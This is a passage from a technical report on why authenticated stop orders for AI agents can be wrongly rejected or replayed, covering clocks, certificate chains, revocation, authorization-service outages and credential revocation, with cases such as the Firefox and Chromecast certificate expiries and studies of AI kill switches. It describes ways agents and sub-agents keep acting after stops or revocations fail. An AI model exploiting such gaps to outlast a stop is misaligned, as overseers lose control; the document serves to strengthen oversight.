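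NTS would not have prevented the 2012 failure, because the wrong year came from the real servers. The client also needs the date before it can use NTS, because it must check a certificate to make the encrypted connection. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol designed to address both problems. The client sends a random number, and the server signs an answer that depends on that number and includes the time and a margin of error. The client checks the signature with a public key it already holds, so it needs no certificate dates. By linking the requests it sends to several servers, the client can also prove that one of them gave a time inconsistent with the others. The internet's main standards body approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol in March 2026, according to the IESG's *Document Action* (2026). A verifier that used Roughtime would also have to protect its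 list of server keys from tampering.

### Dates that software cannot handle

Many devices store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that can't go above 2,147,483,647. They will reach that number on 19 January 2038, and their date will then jump to 13 December 1901. The researchers Darley and Umbelino warn that attackers can trigger the fault today by changing a device's clock, according to SecurityWeek's *The Y2K38 Bug Is a Vulnerability, Not Just a Date Problem*. Umbelino has found hundreds of thousands of devices on the internet that may be vulnerable.

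The fault can disable logins. In September 2025, CISA's *Dover Fueling Solutions ProGauge MagLink LX4 Devices* warned that changing the time on certain fuel-tank monitors could cause authentication errors. The manufacturer had issued updates, and CISA knew of no attacks using the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-55067 Detail* lists failed authentication, locked-out administrators and interrupted leak detection as the effects on another make of tank monitor. A verifier whose clock jumped to 1901 would treat every certificate as not yet valid.

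A correct clock doesn't rule out this kind of fault. Dell's *Data Domain cannot be added to the domain using New Windows Server* describes storage systems that could not log in to networks running Windows Server 2025. The server's reply contained a date in September 2100, which the storage system's software could not process. A verifier might likewise reject an emergency stop order because someone marked it "valid until 2100" to keep it from expiring.

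### Time stamps, counters and random challenges

With a time stamp, the sender writes the current time into the order before signing it. The verifier calculates the order's age and refuses it if the age is outside the window. It then looks for the order's identifier among those it has recently accepted, because an attacker might replay a recorded order within the five minutes. If the identifier is new, the verifier accepts the order and stores the identifier until the window has passed. This method needs only one message in one direction, but the sender's and verifier's clocks must agree.

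A counter uses numbers instead of clocks. If the last order was number 57, the sender signs the next as 58. The verifier accepts it because 58 is higher than its stored number, then stores 58. A recording of order 57 now fails, however recent it is. But if the engineer restores her software from an old backup, it may number the next order 42, and the verifier will reject that order and the sixteen after it. She can fix this by skipping to a number above 58, if she knows what has happened. A verifier that accepted only the next number would be more fragile, because one lost order would block all the later ones. If several people can sign, each needs a separate counter or a reliable way to share one.

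*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, uses a counter in a kill switch built into a graphics processor. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte trigger. A circuit on the chip, invisible to the operating system and the AI model, picks up the trigger from data on its way to memory. The circuit checks the trigger using a stored secret key and the counter and, if it is valid, disables or slows the processor. Forzani implemented the circuit in hardware-description code for two processor designs and confirmed that it accepted correct triggers and rejected replayed ones.

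Authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, or 1.4 microseconds on a chip running at one billion cycles per second, and the circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a graphics processor's area. Speed and circuit area are therefore poor reasons to leave out a freshness check. The tests show that the counter rejects old triggers, but it would also reject a genuine trigger whose number is too low.

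A counter also stops protecting against replay if the verifier loses its stored value. Malhotra and colleagues described how this could happen in a security system for internet routing. Moving the system's clock forward made it discard stored data, including the counter's latest value, so after the clock went back it would accept an old list as current. A verifier should therefore keep its counter in storage that a clock change can't clear.

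With a random challenge, the engineer first asks to stop the agent, and the verifier replies with a large random number that it has not used before. Her software includes the number in the stop order and signs the order. The verifier accepts the order if the number matches, then discards the number so that nobody can use it again. Neither side needs a clock or a long-term record, but the verifier must be able to reach the engineer. If its replies get lost, she can't produce a valid order, even if her own messages arrive.

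In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes random challenges for AI chips that need a current licence to work. Each chip contains thousands of small circuits that generate their own 128-bit numbers, and each licence is valid only for the number it was issued for. Even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. Because random generators are hard to verify, Petrie also suggests adding some circuits that use a stored counter.

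Petrie's chips run only while they have a valid signed licence, so a lost connection eventually stops them. The licences would last for days to prevent unwanted stops. By contrast, a system that runs until it receives a signed stop order keeps running if it loses its connection.

The table compares the three checks under some ordinary faults, assuming that the order's signature and certificates are in order.

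| Fault | Time stamp | Counter | Random challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's clock is an hour fast | Refuses every order | Works | Works |
| The sender's software comes from an old backup | Works | Refuses orders until the number catches up | Works |
| The verifier's replies do not reach the sender | Works | Works | The sender cannot produce a valid order |
| The verifier restarts and loses its stored data | Works, but may accept a recent recording | Works, but may accept any old recording | Refuses an answer to an earlier challenge; a new attempt works |

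No fault in the table makes all three checks refuse a genuine order. A stop order could carry a time stamp, a counter and, if available, the answer to a challenge, and the verifier could accept the order if any of them is fresh. Blocking a genuine order would then require defeating every check, but a replayed order would be accepted if it passed just one. If the time stamp and counter checks each wrongly reject one genuine order in 1,000, independently of each other, both will reject only one genuine order in a million.

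### Better clocks and wider windows

A verifier can compare several time sources and ignore any that disagrees with the rest. It needs at least 2f + 1 sources to outvote f wrong ones, so three sources can tolerate one error and five can tolerate two. This works only if the sources fail independently. In *Year 2000?* (2012), a mailing-list discussion among timekeeping enthusiasts, Danielson called the Naval Observatory's failure a "common mode error" because it affected both servers. If a verifier had used those two servers and one other, the majority would have given the year as 2000. Server names alone don't reveal such links. Beverly (2026), in *On Borrowed Time*, studied the NTP pool, a volunteer network that supplies time to millions of devices, and found that a few servers could dominate it.

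A local timer can make the verifier less dependent on the network. Computers usually have one that counts the time since start-up and that no time server can change. The verifier can get the time from a trusted source when it starts, then add the seconds the timer has counted since, so false time messages that arrive later have no effect. However, the timer resets to zero after a reboot, so the verifier needs a trustworthy time again, and an attacker who can force a restart can choose when that happens.

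Some designers go further and forbid the verifier's clock from moving backwards, so that an attacker can't make old orders look new. But if the clock jumps to 2038 by mistake, the rule stops it from returning to the present, and every genuine order looks years out of date. Somebody authorized must be able to set it back, preferably in person or with approval from a quorum of signers.

Widening the window for stop orders is simpler. If the verifier accepts stop orders with timestamps up to 24 hours in the past or future, instead of five minutes, a clock an hour off no longer matters. The verifier has to keep the orders' identifiers for a day, which takes very little storage. No reasonable window would cover a clock twelve years off, so a counter is still useful as a second check.

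### An old stop order compared with a missed one

Whether to widen the window depends on how much harm a replayed stop order does compared with a missed genuine one. Suppose a false stop costs a company $10,000 in lost work, while a blocked stop costs it $2 million in deleted records. Widening the window is then worthwhile as long as it causes fewer than 200 extra false stops for every blocked stop it prevents. If a sudden halt is itself dangerous, as in a chemical plant, a narrower window may be better.

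If the verifier keeps a record of the orders it has accepted, an attacker can use only recordings of orders that never arrived, and each only once. The engineer might send three stop orders during a network fault, and an attacker who kept copies could deliver them one by one after the agent restarts. To prevent this, the signed restart order can cancel all stop orders signed before it. The verifier compares the times written in the two orders, so this check doesn't depend on its own clock. But it must reject a restart order dated far in the future, which would cancel stop orders nobody has signed yet.

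Replaying an old restart order does more harm than replaying an old stop order, because it undoes a genuine stop. A restart should therefore require a random challenge, even if stop orders have a 24-hour window. If the return channel is down, the agent stays halted for longer, which is usually the less harmful mistake. If Forzani's switch is a plain toggle, where each valid trigger reverses the current state, it can't apply different checks to stops and restarts. An old trigger could turn a stopped processor back on, so every trigger needs the random challenge. An operator who gets no acknowledgement also can't safely send a second trigger, because if the first one worked, the second would restart the processor. Separate messages for stopping and restarting would avoid both problems.

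## Certificate chains, expiry and revocation

A stop order can be fresh and correctly signed and still fail verification because of the certificates that come with it. Certificates expire, their issuers can revoke them, and each is valid only for certain purposes.

### From the engineer's key to the root

The engineer whose agent is deleting customer records sends her stop order with two certificates. The first is her own, signed by the company's security office. The second is the security office's intermediate certificate, signed with the company's root key.

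The verifier takes the signer's public key from her certificate and uses it to check the signature on the order. If she replaced her key last week and her software still attaches the old certificate, the check fails.

The verifier then has to check whether her certificate is genuine. The certificate lists the security office as its issuer, so the verifier tests its signature with the public key in the security office's own certificate, called the intermediate. If her software didn't attach the intermediate, the verifier doesn't have that key. Many web browsers can download a missing intermediate, but a verifier without internet access has to refuse the order.

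The verifier checks the intermediate certificate in the same way, which leads it to the root. No higher authority signs the root, so the verifier compares it with the copy stored as its trust anchor. The comparison fails if someone has deleted that copy, or if the company has moved to a new root that this verifier never received.

Every certificate must also be in date. The chain works only while

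latest start date ≤ now ≤ earliest expiry date,

counting all the certificates in it. Suppose the engineer's certificate is valid until the end of 2027 and the root until 2040, but the intermediate expires on 1 March 2027. Her orders then fail from March, although her own certificate has ten months left. (A wrong clock can cause the same refusal on any day.)

Certificates in the common X.509 format also state what their keys may do. The engineer's renewed certificate might permit signing email but not stop orders, because the security office used the wrong template. An intermediate's certificate must permit it to issue other certificates, and may limit how many further intermediates can follow it in the chain. A company that adds a regional office to the chain can exceed that limit without noticing. Certificates can also contain fields marked "critical", and a verifier that doesn't recognize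 such a field must reject the certificate. An upgrade to the issuing software that adds a new critical field could make every older verifier refuse genuine orders.

Finally, the verifier checks whether an issuer has revoked any of the certificates, which means withdrawing them early, usually because someone stole the key or its owner left the company. A clerk who revokes the wrong engineer's certificate blocks that engineer's stop orders, and revoking the intermediate certificate by mistake blocks everyone's.

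### An expired intermediate in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, let an intermediate certificate expire just after 01:00 UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox runs add-ons, small programs that extend the browser, only if their signatures lead back to Mozilla's root certificate. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) explains that nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons shared the expired certificate. Almost all stopped working for millions of users, according to *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019).

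The failures appeared gradually because each browser rechecks its add-ons about once every 24 hours. A verifier for stop orders may check a certificate chain only when an order arrives, so an expired intermediate certificate could go unnoticed until the engineer sends a stop order during an emergency.

Mozilla's staff knew when the intermediate certificate would expire, but the teams that ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored certificate dates. Firefox did ignore the dates of certificates at the end of the chain, a change Mozilla had made after an earlier outage, but a shared software library still checked the intermediate's date. Saint-Andre and Miller blame these conflicting assumptions more than a missed renewal, and note that the testing teams had no test for an expired intermediate.

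The repair worked because Firefox, when building a chain, tries any suitable certificate available to it, including ones that did not come with the add-on. Mozilla issued a new intermediate with the same name and public key as the old one, so the existing signatures became valid again and Mozilla did not have to re-sign 15,000 add-ons. An engineer first had to drive to the secure site that held the root key offline. The team then made several false starts, each taking an hour or two of testing, before it had the right certificate.

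Mozilla wrote another add-on to install the new certificate in people's browsers, signed the add-on with that certificate, and sent it out through a system built for research studies. The repair depended on the add-on mechanism and on the same root certificate, but not on the expired one. Mozilla shipped it less than nine hours after learning of the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. People who had switched off studies or who used Firefox on Android did not receive it and needed a new version of the browser.

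### Chromecasts that could not be set up again

Google's Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video from the internet. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and the related Chromecast Audio stopped working. Thomson, a journalist, reported that a ten-year intermediate certificate had expired at 16:44 UTC. Google's public updates (2025) did not give the cause or the number of devices affected. A user on the company's forum guessed, without citing a source, that about 100 million certificates needed replacing.

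Google began sending out new firmware on 13 March and declared the disruption over on 17 March, eight days after it started. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* describes how a user analysed the update and found a new certificate with the same key, valid until 2045. The devices could still download firmware, so this repair evidently did not depend on the expired certificate.

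Owners who had reset their devices to factory settings had to wait longer, because the setup process no longer worked. They needed an updated phone app, which reached all users on 20 March. Google told people not to reset, but several users replied that its troubleshooting guide had told them to. An operator whose verifier rejects valid stop orders may also be tempted to reset it, and could lose whatever still worked.

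Some owners completed the setup by moving their phone's date back to before 9 March. Setting a verifier's clock back would also make an expired certificate pass as valid, but new stop orders could then fail the freshness check.

### Secure Boot after June 2026

Secure Boot, a feature of Windows PCs, checks that the first software a computer runs at startup has a trusted signature. The certificates behind it date from 2011, and Microsoft (2025) listed their expiry dates as 24 June, 27 June and 19 October 2026. The renewal covered more than 1 billion devices, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft prepares to refresh Secure Boot's digital certificate* (2026).

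Five days after the last expiry date, Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the new certificates still started but no longer received security fixes for the start-up process. Firefox had treated every signature that depended on an expired certificate as invalid. But in Secure Boot, expiry only prevents Microsoft from signing anything new with the old certificates, as Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) explains. PCs still accept the signatures Microsoft made with them before.

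Microsoft had included the replacement certificates in its Windows updates since May 2025, and a PC can install them even after the old ones expire. But the repair depended on the PC's manufacturer, because only the manufacturer can authorize changes at the top of the chain. Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that some manufacturers had stopped supporting certain models or could no longer supply the firmware those models needed. It is unclear how many PCs this leaves without new certificates.

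The renewal also caused failures. HP's April 2026 firmware updates left some business laptops and workstations unable to start, or stuck asking for a recovery key, when they tried to apply the new certificates. Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026) reports that HP later published corrected firmware. In July, Microsoft blocked the Secure Boot update on devices where it was failing, according to Collins's *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (2026).

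A company that buys its verifier from a supplier could depend on an outside root key in the same way. If the supplier closes and nobody else holds that key, existing signers can still stop the agent until their certificates expire, but nobody can authorize new signers.

### When the status server does not answer

A certificate contains its validity dates, but a verifier has to get its revocation status from another source. It can query the issuer's server about one certificate at a time, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), or download a list of all the certificates the issuer has revoked. If the server doesn't respond, a strict verifier rejects the certificate and a lenient one accepts it.

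| Status server | Engineer's key | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Good | Accepts the order | Accepts the order |
| Answers | Stolen and revoked | Refuses the order | Refuses the order |
| No answer | Good | Refuses the order: a blocked stop | Accepts the order |
| No answer | Stolen and revoked | Refuses the order | Accepts the order: a false stop |

Anyone who controls the network between the verifier and the status server can block the verifier's revocation checks. Dropping one small query makes a strict verifier reject the engineer's order, even though the order arrived intact. A lenient verifier would accept the order, but it would also let a thief who drops the query keep using a stolen key after it has been revoked, so lenient checking stops only thieves who can't interfere with the network.

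With the earlier figures, a blocked stop caused 200 times as much loss as a false stop, which favours checking stop orders leniently. Restart orders should get strict checking, just as they need a stricter freshness check.

Web browsers face a different tradeoff, because accepting a revoked certificate can give a user's password to an impostor. Even so, they mostly ignored failed OCSP checks. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* describes an attempt at stricter checking called Must-Staple, in which a website's certificate required the site to supply recent proof that the certificate hadn't been revoked. Few site owners wanted their site's availability to depend on a server they didn't control, and OCSP servers were "notoriously overloaded and unstable", according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

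Certificate authorities, the organizations that issue certificates to websites, have since begun to abandon OCSP. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, switched off its service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query showed the authority which website someone was visiting. The service also took considerable resources to run, according to *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* by ISRG, the organization behind Let's Encrypt. Google's certificate authority planned to follow, but postponed the change to 1 May 2026 when customers asked for more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

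Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists, and browsers increasingly keep revocation data on the user's device. Firefox's system, CRLite, compresses the data enough to store every revocation, with updates of about 300 kilobytes a day. Firefox can then check a certificate without a network connection, according to CyberInsider's *Firefox 142 introduces CRLite for private certificate revocation*. Mozilla says other browsers store only a small fraction of revocations.

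Privacy matters less for stop orders, because the company usually runs both the verifier and the status server, but the gain in reliability applies in full. A company with a few dozen signers would have a tiny revocation list, so a verifier could keep its own copy and check orders while the network was down. An attacker could no longer block an order by dropping a status query, but could still prevent the copy from being updated.

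### Frozen on an old trust list

The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, describes a freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps giving a computer the same old files or blocks the new ones. The old files have valid signatures, and their version numbers are no lower than before, so the computer has no sign that newer files exist.

Suppose five people can sign stop orders, and any three must agree. In March two of them leave, and the company sends its verifiers a new trust list with two replacements. One verifier never receives the list, so in October it still recognizes only three of the five current signers, and all three must sign. The rule has in effect become 3-of-3, which cuts the success rate from the 99.9% in the earlier table to 85.7%. The verifier doesn't count signatures from the two replacements, but it still counts any made with the keys of the two people who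 left.

PCs with only the 2011 Secure Boot certificates are in a similar position without any attacker. They still start, but Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears* warns that they may miss future lists of revoked start-up software. They may also reject good software, refusing to start Windows if the software that loads it carries a 2023 signature. A PC with the new certificates can return to this state if someone resets its firmware to old default settings. Microsoft tells the owner to restore the missing certificate from a USB drive. Restoring a verifier from an old backup could undo a change of signers in the same way.

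A sender can easily believe that an update has arrived when it hasn't taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with gateways that decide which tools an AI agent may use. Their system withdrew an agent's permission and sent the revocation to two relay servers, each serving four gateways. Both relays stored the message and reported success, but the researchers had cut the link between one relay and its gateways, so those four gateways kept accepting the agent's requests. In each of 30 trials, 112 of 225 forbidden actions went through, and a second run on separate machines gave the same result.

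The figure of 112 doesn't estimate how often such failures happen, because the researchers had assigned exactly that many requests to the four cut-off gateways. The experiment does show that a relay's confirmation is poor evidence that a change has taken effect. A company changing its signers should wait for each verifier to report which trust list it is using before retiring the old keys. Liu and colleagues add that no protocol can get new information to an unreachable gateway.

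The Update Framework deals with freezing by giving its files expiry dates. The publisher frequently signs a small file that identifies the current version and expires soon after signing. A computer that receives no fresh copy can detect that it may be out of date, but not what it has missed.

If a verifier refuses every stop order once its revocation list expires, an attacker can block all stops by blocking updates to the list for long enough. The verifier should instead raise an alert and keep accepting stop orders from the signers it knows. The drawback is that a removed signer can still cause a false stop if the verifier didn't receive the update removing them.

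### Shorter chains and a separate way to repair them

The simplest chain has no intermediate, so the root key signs each engineer's certificate directly. That leaves one fewer certificate that could expire or need revoking, but somebody must fetch the root key from its vault whenever an engineer joins. Mozilla's engineer had to drive to fetch the root key only because an intermediate had failed. A company with a few signers who rarely change could accept the inconvenience.

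With pinning, the verifier stores each signer's public key itself and needs no certificates, so nothing expires and there is no status server to reach. But every change of signers must then reach every verifier, and a verifier that misses one keeps using the old list. A sensible compromise is to use certificates for everyday signers and pin one or two emergency keys, such as the reserve key in the safe. If the certificate chain fails, at least one key can then still stop the agent, provided that the emergency key doesn't also need signatures from people who rely on the chain.

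Where certificates remain, their validity periods should overlap. If a root certificate lasts for V months and the company distributes a new one every I months, a verifier can go without updates for up to

V − I

months before it has no valid root. Roots that last 24 months and arrive every 12 leave a year to find and repair a verifier that missed one. Issuing the new root in month 23 would leave a month. The company must also keep signing under the old root until every verifier has the new one, or attach certificates for both. The intermediate is easier to renew because it travels with the order, and the engineer's software needs only the new copy.

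An expired certificate is not evidence that anyone has stolen a key, so a verifier could accept stop orders under recently expired certificates and raise an alert each time. It would still reject restart orders under expired certificates. Secure Boot similarly kept PCs running through the certificate expiry by tolerating old signatures. The risk is that a former employee could still stop the agent if the company let their certificate expire instead of revoking it.

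A verifier can also check certificate chains before an emergency, for example by checking every signer's chain each night and keeping a successful result for a week. If an intermediate certificate expires on Tuesday, Monday night's result remains valid until the following Monday, so the company has until then to replace the certificate. Mozilla improvised something similar by having browsers that had not yet rechecked their add-ons skip the check. A stored result should not override a revocation that has reached the verifier, because someone with a stolen key could then keep using it for up to a week after it was revoked.

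None of this helps if a broken certificate chain can only be repaired through that same chain. Windows Update, which delivers fixes to PCs, relies on certificates that expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027. A PC that lacks the right update by then won't be able to connect and download it. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) therefore directs administrators to a separate online catalogue, where they can download the update and install it themselves. After its outage, Mozilla concluded that it needed a way to send updates "even when — especially when — everything else is down".

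For a verifier, that could mean a repair key with no expiry date, pinned in advance and used only to sign new trust lists. A technician could then carry a signed list to the machine on a USB drive. Using the repair key should require the same quorum as any other change of signers. The security office should also prepare and test the next intermediate certificate before the current one expires.

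## The authorization service and the connection to it

A valid certificate chain shows who signed a stop order, but not whether that person may stop this system today. The engineer who signed it may have changed teams last week, or her authority may cover the customer database but not the payment system. These facts change too often to write into certificates, so many companies keep them in a central authorization service, which the verifier queries after checking the signature.

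When someone leaves, the company changes one entry in the authorization service, and every verifier that queries the service gets the update. But a stop now also depends on another computer and the network connection to it.

### One question before the agent stops

Suppose the engineer's order to stop the agent deleting customer records arrives fresh and correctly signed. The verifier looks up the authorization service's network address, opens an encrypted connection, proves its identity and sends a query with the engineer's name, the agent's name and the action "stop". The service finds the engineer in its records, applies the company's rules and replies "allow". The verifier then passes on the order, and the agent stops.

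The service usually depends on other systems. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that rules on every action an AI agent proposes. It also holds the kill switches, which are flags that an operator can set to stop an agent or a tool immediately. Before answering, the service queries a database, an in-memory store and a policy engine, and evaluates the rules with two separate programs that must agree. It then saves the decision to a permanent record. If any of these steps fails, the client gets an error instead of a decision.

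Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network cuts and full storage, while sending the service 155,946 requests. The service had recorded every decision a client received. But 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived after the client's two-second deadline, and another 287 requests got no answer even though the service had recorded a decision. If these had been queries about stop orders, the record could show an approved stop while the agent kept running. The faults were deliberate and everything ran on one laptop, so the figures don't predict how often this would happen in practice.

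Saving a record before every answer makes sense for refunds, because an auditor may later ask who approved one. If the same rule applies to stop orders, a full disk can keep the agent running. The verifier could instead stop the agent, note this on its own disk and send the note to the central record later. Shaw's system has a similar setting, "open_with_alert", which lets an action go ahead without an answer once the client has saved a note of it. The alternative, "closed", refuses the action if there is no answer.

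"Open_with_alert" would suit stop orders, but it is also the default for the agents' own actions. If an operator sets an agent's kill switch and the service then becomes unreachable, an agent on the default setting can keep acting. The documentation recommends "closed" for any agent whose rules the company intends to enforce. With that setting, Shaw found no action that ran without a recorded approval.

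### No answer and wrong answers

A crashed service is hard to distinguish from a failed network, because in both cases the verifier gets no answer. A service with the wrong policy is harder to notice, since it promptly returns a normal-looking "deny". Someone may have removed the engineer from the on-call list by mistake, or on purpose, much as an agent in Sahoo and Shenk's example flagged the official. The table compares three designs for a stop order with a valid signature.

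| What the service does | Verifier requires an approval | Verifier accepts the signature alone if it gets no answer | Verifier also has a local list that the service cannot shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly approves the engineer | The agent stops | The agent stops | The agent stops |
| Gives no answer | Blocked stop | The agent stops | The agent stops if the engineer is on the list |
| Wrongly refuses the engineer | Blocked stop | Blocked stop | The agent stops if the engineer is on the list |
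| Wrongly approves someone who has lost authority | False stop | False stop | False stop |

Only the local list helps against a wrong refusal. *ARACDE* (2026), a design for adding an outside authorization service to existing databases, uses the same principle. The database keeps its own permissions, and the outside service can add to them but never take any away. An attacker who controls the service can let too many people in, but can't lock out anyone the database admits. If stop orders were verified this way, such an attacker could cause a false stop but couldn't block a genuine order from someone on the local list. The list should be short, because removing someone from it means updating every verifier.

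Even a reliable authorization service may be unavailable in an emergency. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If emergencies came at random times, a verifier that requires the service's approval would reject about one genuine stop order in 1,000 because of these outages. But the same fault can make the agent malfunction and take down the service. If one emergency in ten has such a shared cause, the verifier rejects about one genuine order in ten.

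### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

Google's cloud has a central system called Service Control that helps check that each request is authorized and within the customer's quota, the amount of a service the customer may use. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Google Cloud customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's full incident report about the day this system failed.

On 29 May 2025, Google added code to Service Control for new quota checks. It released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the release because no policy used it yet. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields was inserted, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted, read the same data and crashed again. As a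 result, Google's cloud rejected valid requests worldwide.

The gradual release would have limited the damage from code that failed immediately, but it did not protect against bad data that arrived everywhere at once. A company that sends a new stop policy to all its verifiers in one step takes the same risk.

Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had built a "red button" for switching off the new check, and they had applied it everywhere about 40 minutes after the incident began. Recovery in the largest regions took longer, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database. Customers heard nothing official for about an hour because the outage had also taken down the system for publishing incident reports. An operator's instructions for an emergency stop should therefore be kept somewhere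 that doesn't depend on the authorization service.

Google (2025) put the total duration at three hours and listed Identity and Access Management, its service for managing permissions, among the affected products. Infrastructure that customers were already renting kept running. This helped most customers, but the command to stop an agent on a rented machine could have failed while the machine kept running. Google reported no such case.

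Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that "fail open", so that requests still get through when one check breaks. Skipping a quota check for an hour lets some customers use more than their allowance, which is less harmful than an outage. But private data could be exposed if the system skips the check on who may read a file. Google did not say whether its promise covers access checks like this one.

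Failing open suits stop orders for the same reason that lenient revocation checks do, while a restart order should wait until the service answers.

Google also promised to roll out policy data gradually, leaving time to detect errors. For stop orders, a company could send each new policy to one verifier first and check that it still accepts orders from the right people. Central services will still sometimes fail. Google Cloud (2026) reported that problems in its Oregon region on 20 August 2026 lasted 2 hours and 22 minutes and again affected Identity and Access Management.

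### Polish wind and solar farms cut off from the grid operators

The connection can fail while the central service works normally. On 29 December 2025, attackers cut grid operators off from at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national cybersecurity response teams, explains that each farm joins the grid at a substation, which usually has no staff. The grid operator monitors and controls the substation remotely through a small computer on site.

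The attackers damaged these computers, mostly by loading corrupted software that made them restart endlessly. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept producing electricity.

This attack cut the control path and did not corrupt any signature checks. The report describes no stop order that arrived and failed verification. It discusses signatures only because some of the computers could check the signature on new software before installing it. Nobody had switched that feature on, and a flaw in it would have let an attacker bypass it even if it had been on.

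The farms kept running after losing contact, which did little harm. According to CERT Polska, the attack did not affect the stability of the Polish grid, and even losing the output of all 30 sites would not have. If the farms had been designed to shut down on losing contact, the attackers would have caused 30 false stops during a cold spell. Continuing to run without contact is much more dangerous for an agent that is deleting records.

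A few months later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described a related attack on a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. From a wind farm, the attackers entered the private mobile network that connected the grid operator to equipment at many sites. A common configuration mistake let any device on that network connect to any other, and the attackers used the network to get into the plant. They stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and set a password to keep the staff out.

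CERT Polska recommends that plants treat such networks as untrusted. A private line to an authorization service needs the same caution, because an attacker on the line could send a false "deny". The service can sign its answers to prevent this, but the verifier then has to keep one more key correct.

### Stopping an AI agent by revoking its credentials

An overseer can also stop an agent without sending it an order, by withdrawing the credentials it needs to read files, change databases or send email. Every tool should then refuse the agent's requests, whether or not the agent cooperates. Here, a tool that refuses whatever it can't verify helps the overseer. But the withdrawal must reach every place that accepts the credentials.

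The gateways that Liu and colleagues cut off kept accepting requests because they held their own copies of the agent's permissions. The researchers also tested a live agent on file and database tasks, revoking its permission after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls in 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When a relay stored the revocation but did not pass it on, the gateways accepted 344 calls after the revocation in another 20 runs, causing 145 changes to files and databases. The number of calls differed partly because the agent soon gave up when the gateways refused them.

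Sub-agents make revocation harder. Suppose the agent moving the customer records has created a second agent to remove duplicates and given it its own credentials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how sub-agents can continue "invisibly and ungoverned" after someone terminates their supervising agent. Similarly, if someone revokes only the first agent's credentials, the second agent can continue working with its own.

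The obvious remedy is to revoke everything that the first agent delegated, directly or indirectly. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, show that this can stop too many agents or too few. It stops too many if a sub-agent also works for someone else who has every right to use it. It stops too few if the company follows only its own records and a sub-agent runs at a supplier. They represent delegations as arrows between agents and define the agents that should lose authority when someone withdraws delegation e as

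T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e}).

G is the whole network of delegations, and reach(G) contains every agent that a valid series of delegations connects to an authorized starting point. The formula therefore gives the agents that depended entirely on e.

Applying the formula to one delegation at a time can block a stop. Suppose the migration agent and a billing agent have both delegated work to the duplicate remover, and the engineer withdraws both delegations at once. If the software assesses each withdrawal separately, the other delegation still counts as support for the duplicate remover each time, so no agent loses authority and the duplicate remover keeps working. Removing both delegations from the network before calculating gives the right answer.

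In an emergency, it is usually better to stop too many agents than too few, because the company can restart any it stopped unnecessarily. An agent at a supplier is a bigger problem. With *VERA*, the supplier could check which agents had lost authority without asking a central service, but only after receiving the revocation.

### Work that is already under way

Revoking credentials may not cancel a request that another system has already accepted. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) note that delayed operations can outlast the approvals behind them, and that a retry may repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. *Stop Means Stop* found that actions in widely used agent frameworks could still take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation.

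Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which every sign suggests that the agent has stopped. Before the shutdown, the agent places a job in an outside company's queue. The overseer's software then receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and detects that its program has exited. The cancellation, revocation and exit are all real, but the job is still in the queue, and a remote worker can carry it out.

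The protocol first retires the agent's authority at the source, so that nobody can issue new credentials under it. Every system that could carry out the agent's requests then installs a barrier against the old authority and lists any requests it accepted beforehand. Finally, the protocol matches each message sent between systems with a record of what happened to it. Without this step, one system could report that it had no work left just after sending a job, and the next could report the same just before receiving it.

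Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with a worker program that had already scheduled an action when the shutdown began. When the controlling software only cancelled the task, the action went through in both trials. It also went through when the software retired the old authority but the receiving system had no barrier. With a barrier in place, the receiving system refused the action. The actions were simulated records on a local machine, so the tests show that the mechanism works in principle, but they don't show that real cloud providers would supply the barriers and lists it needs.

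### Why "indeterminate" is a useful answer

The protocol gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the old authority can no longer cause any new action in the systems it covers. "Not quiescent" means the protocol found something still active, such as a queued job. "Indeterminate" means it found nothing active, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

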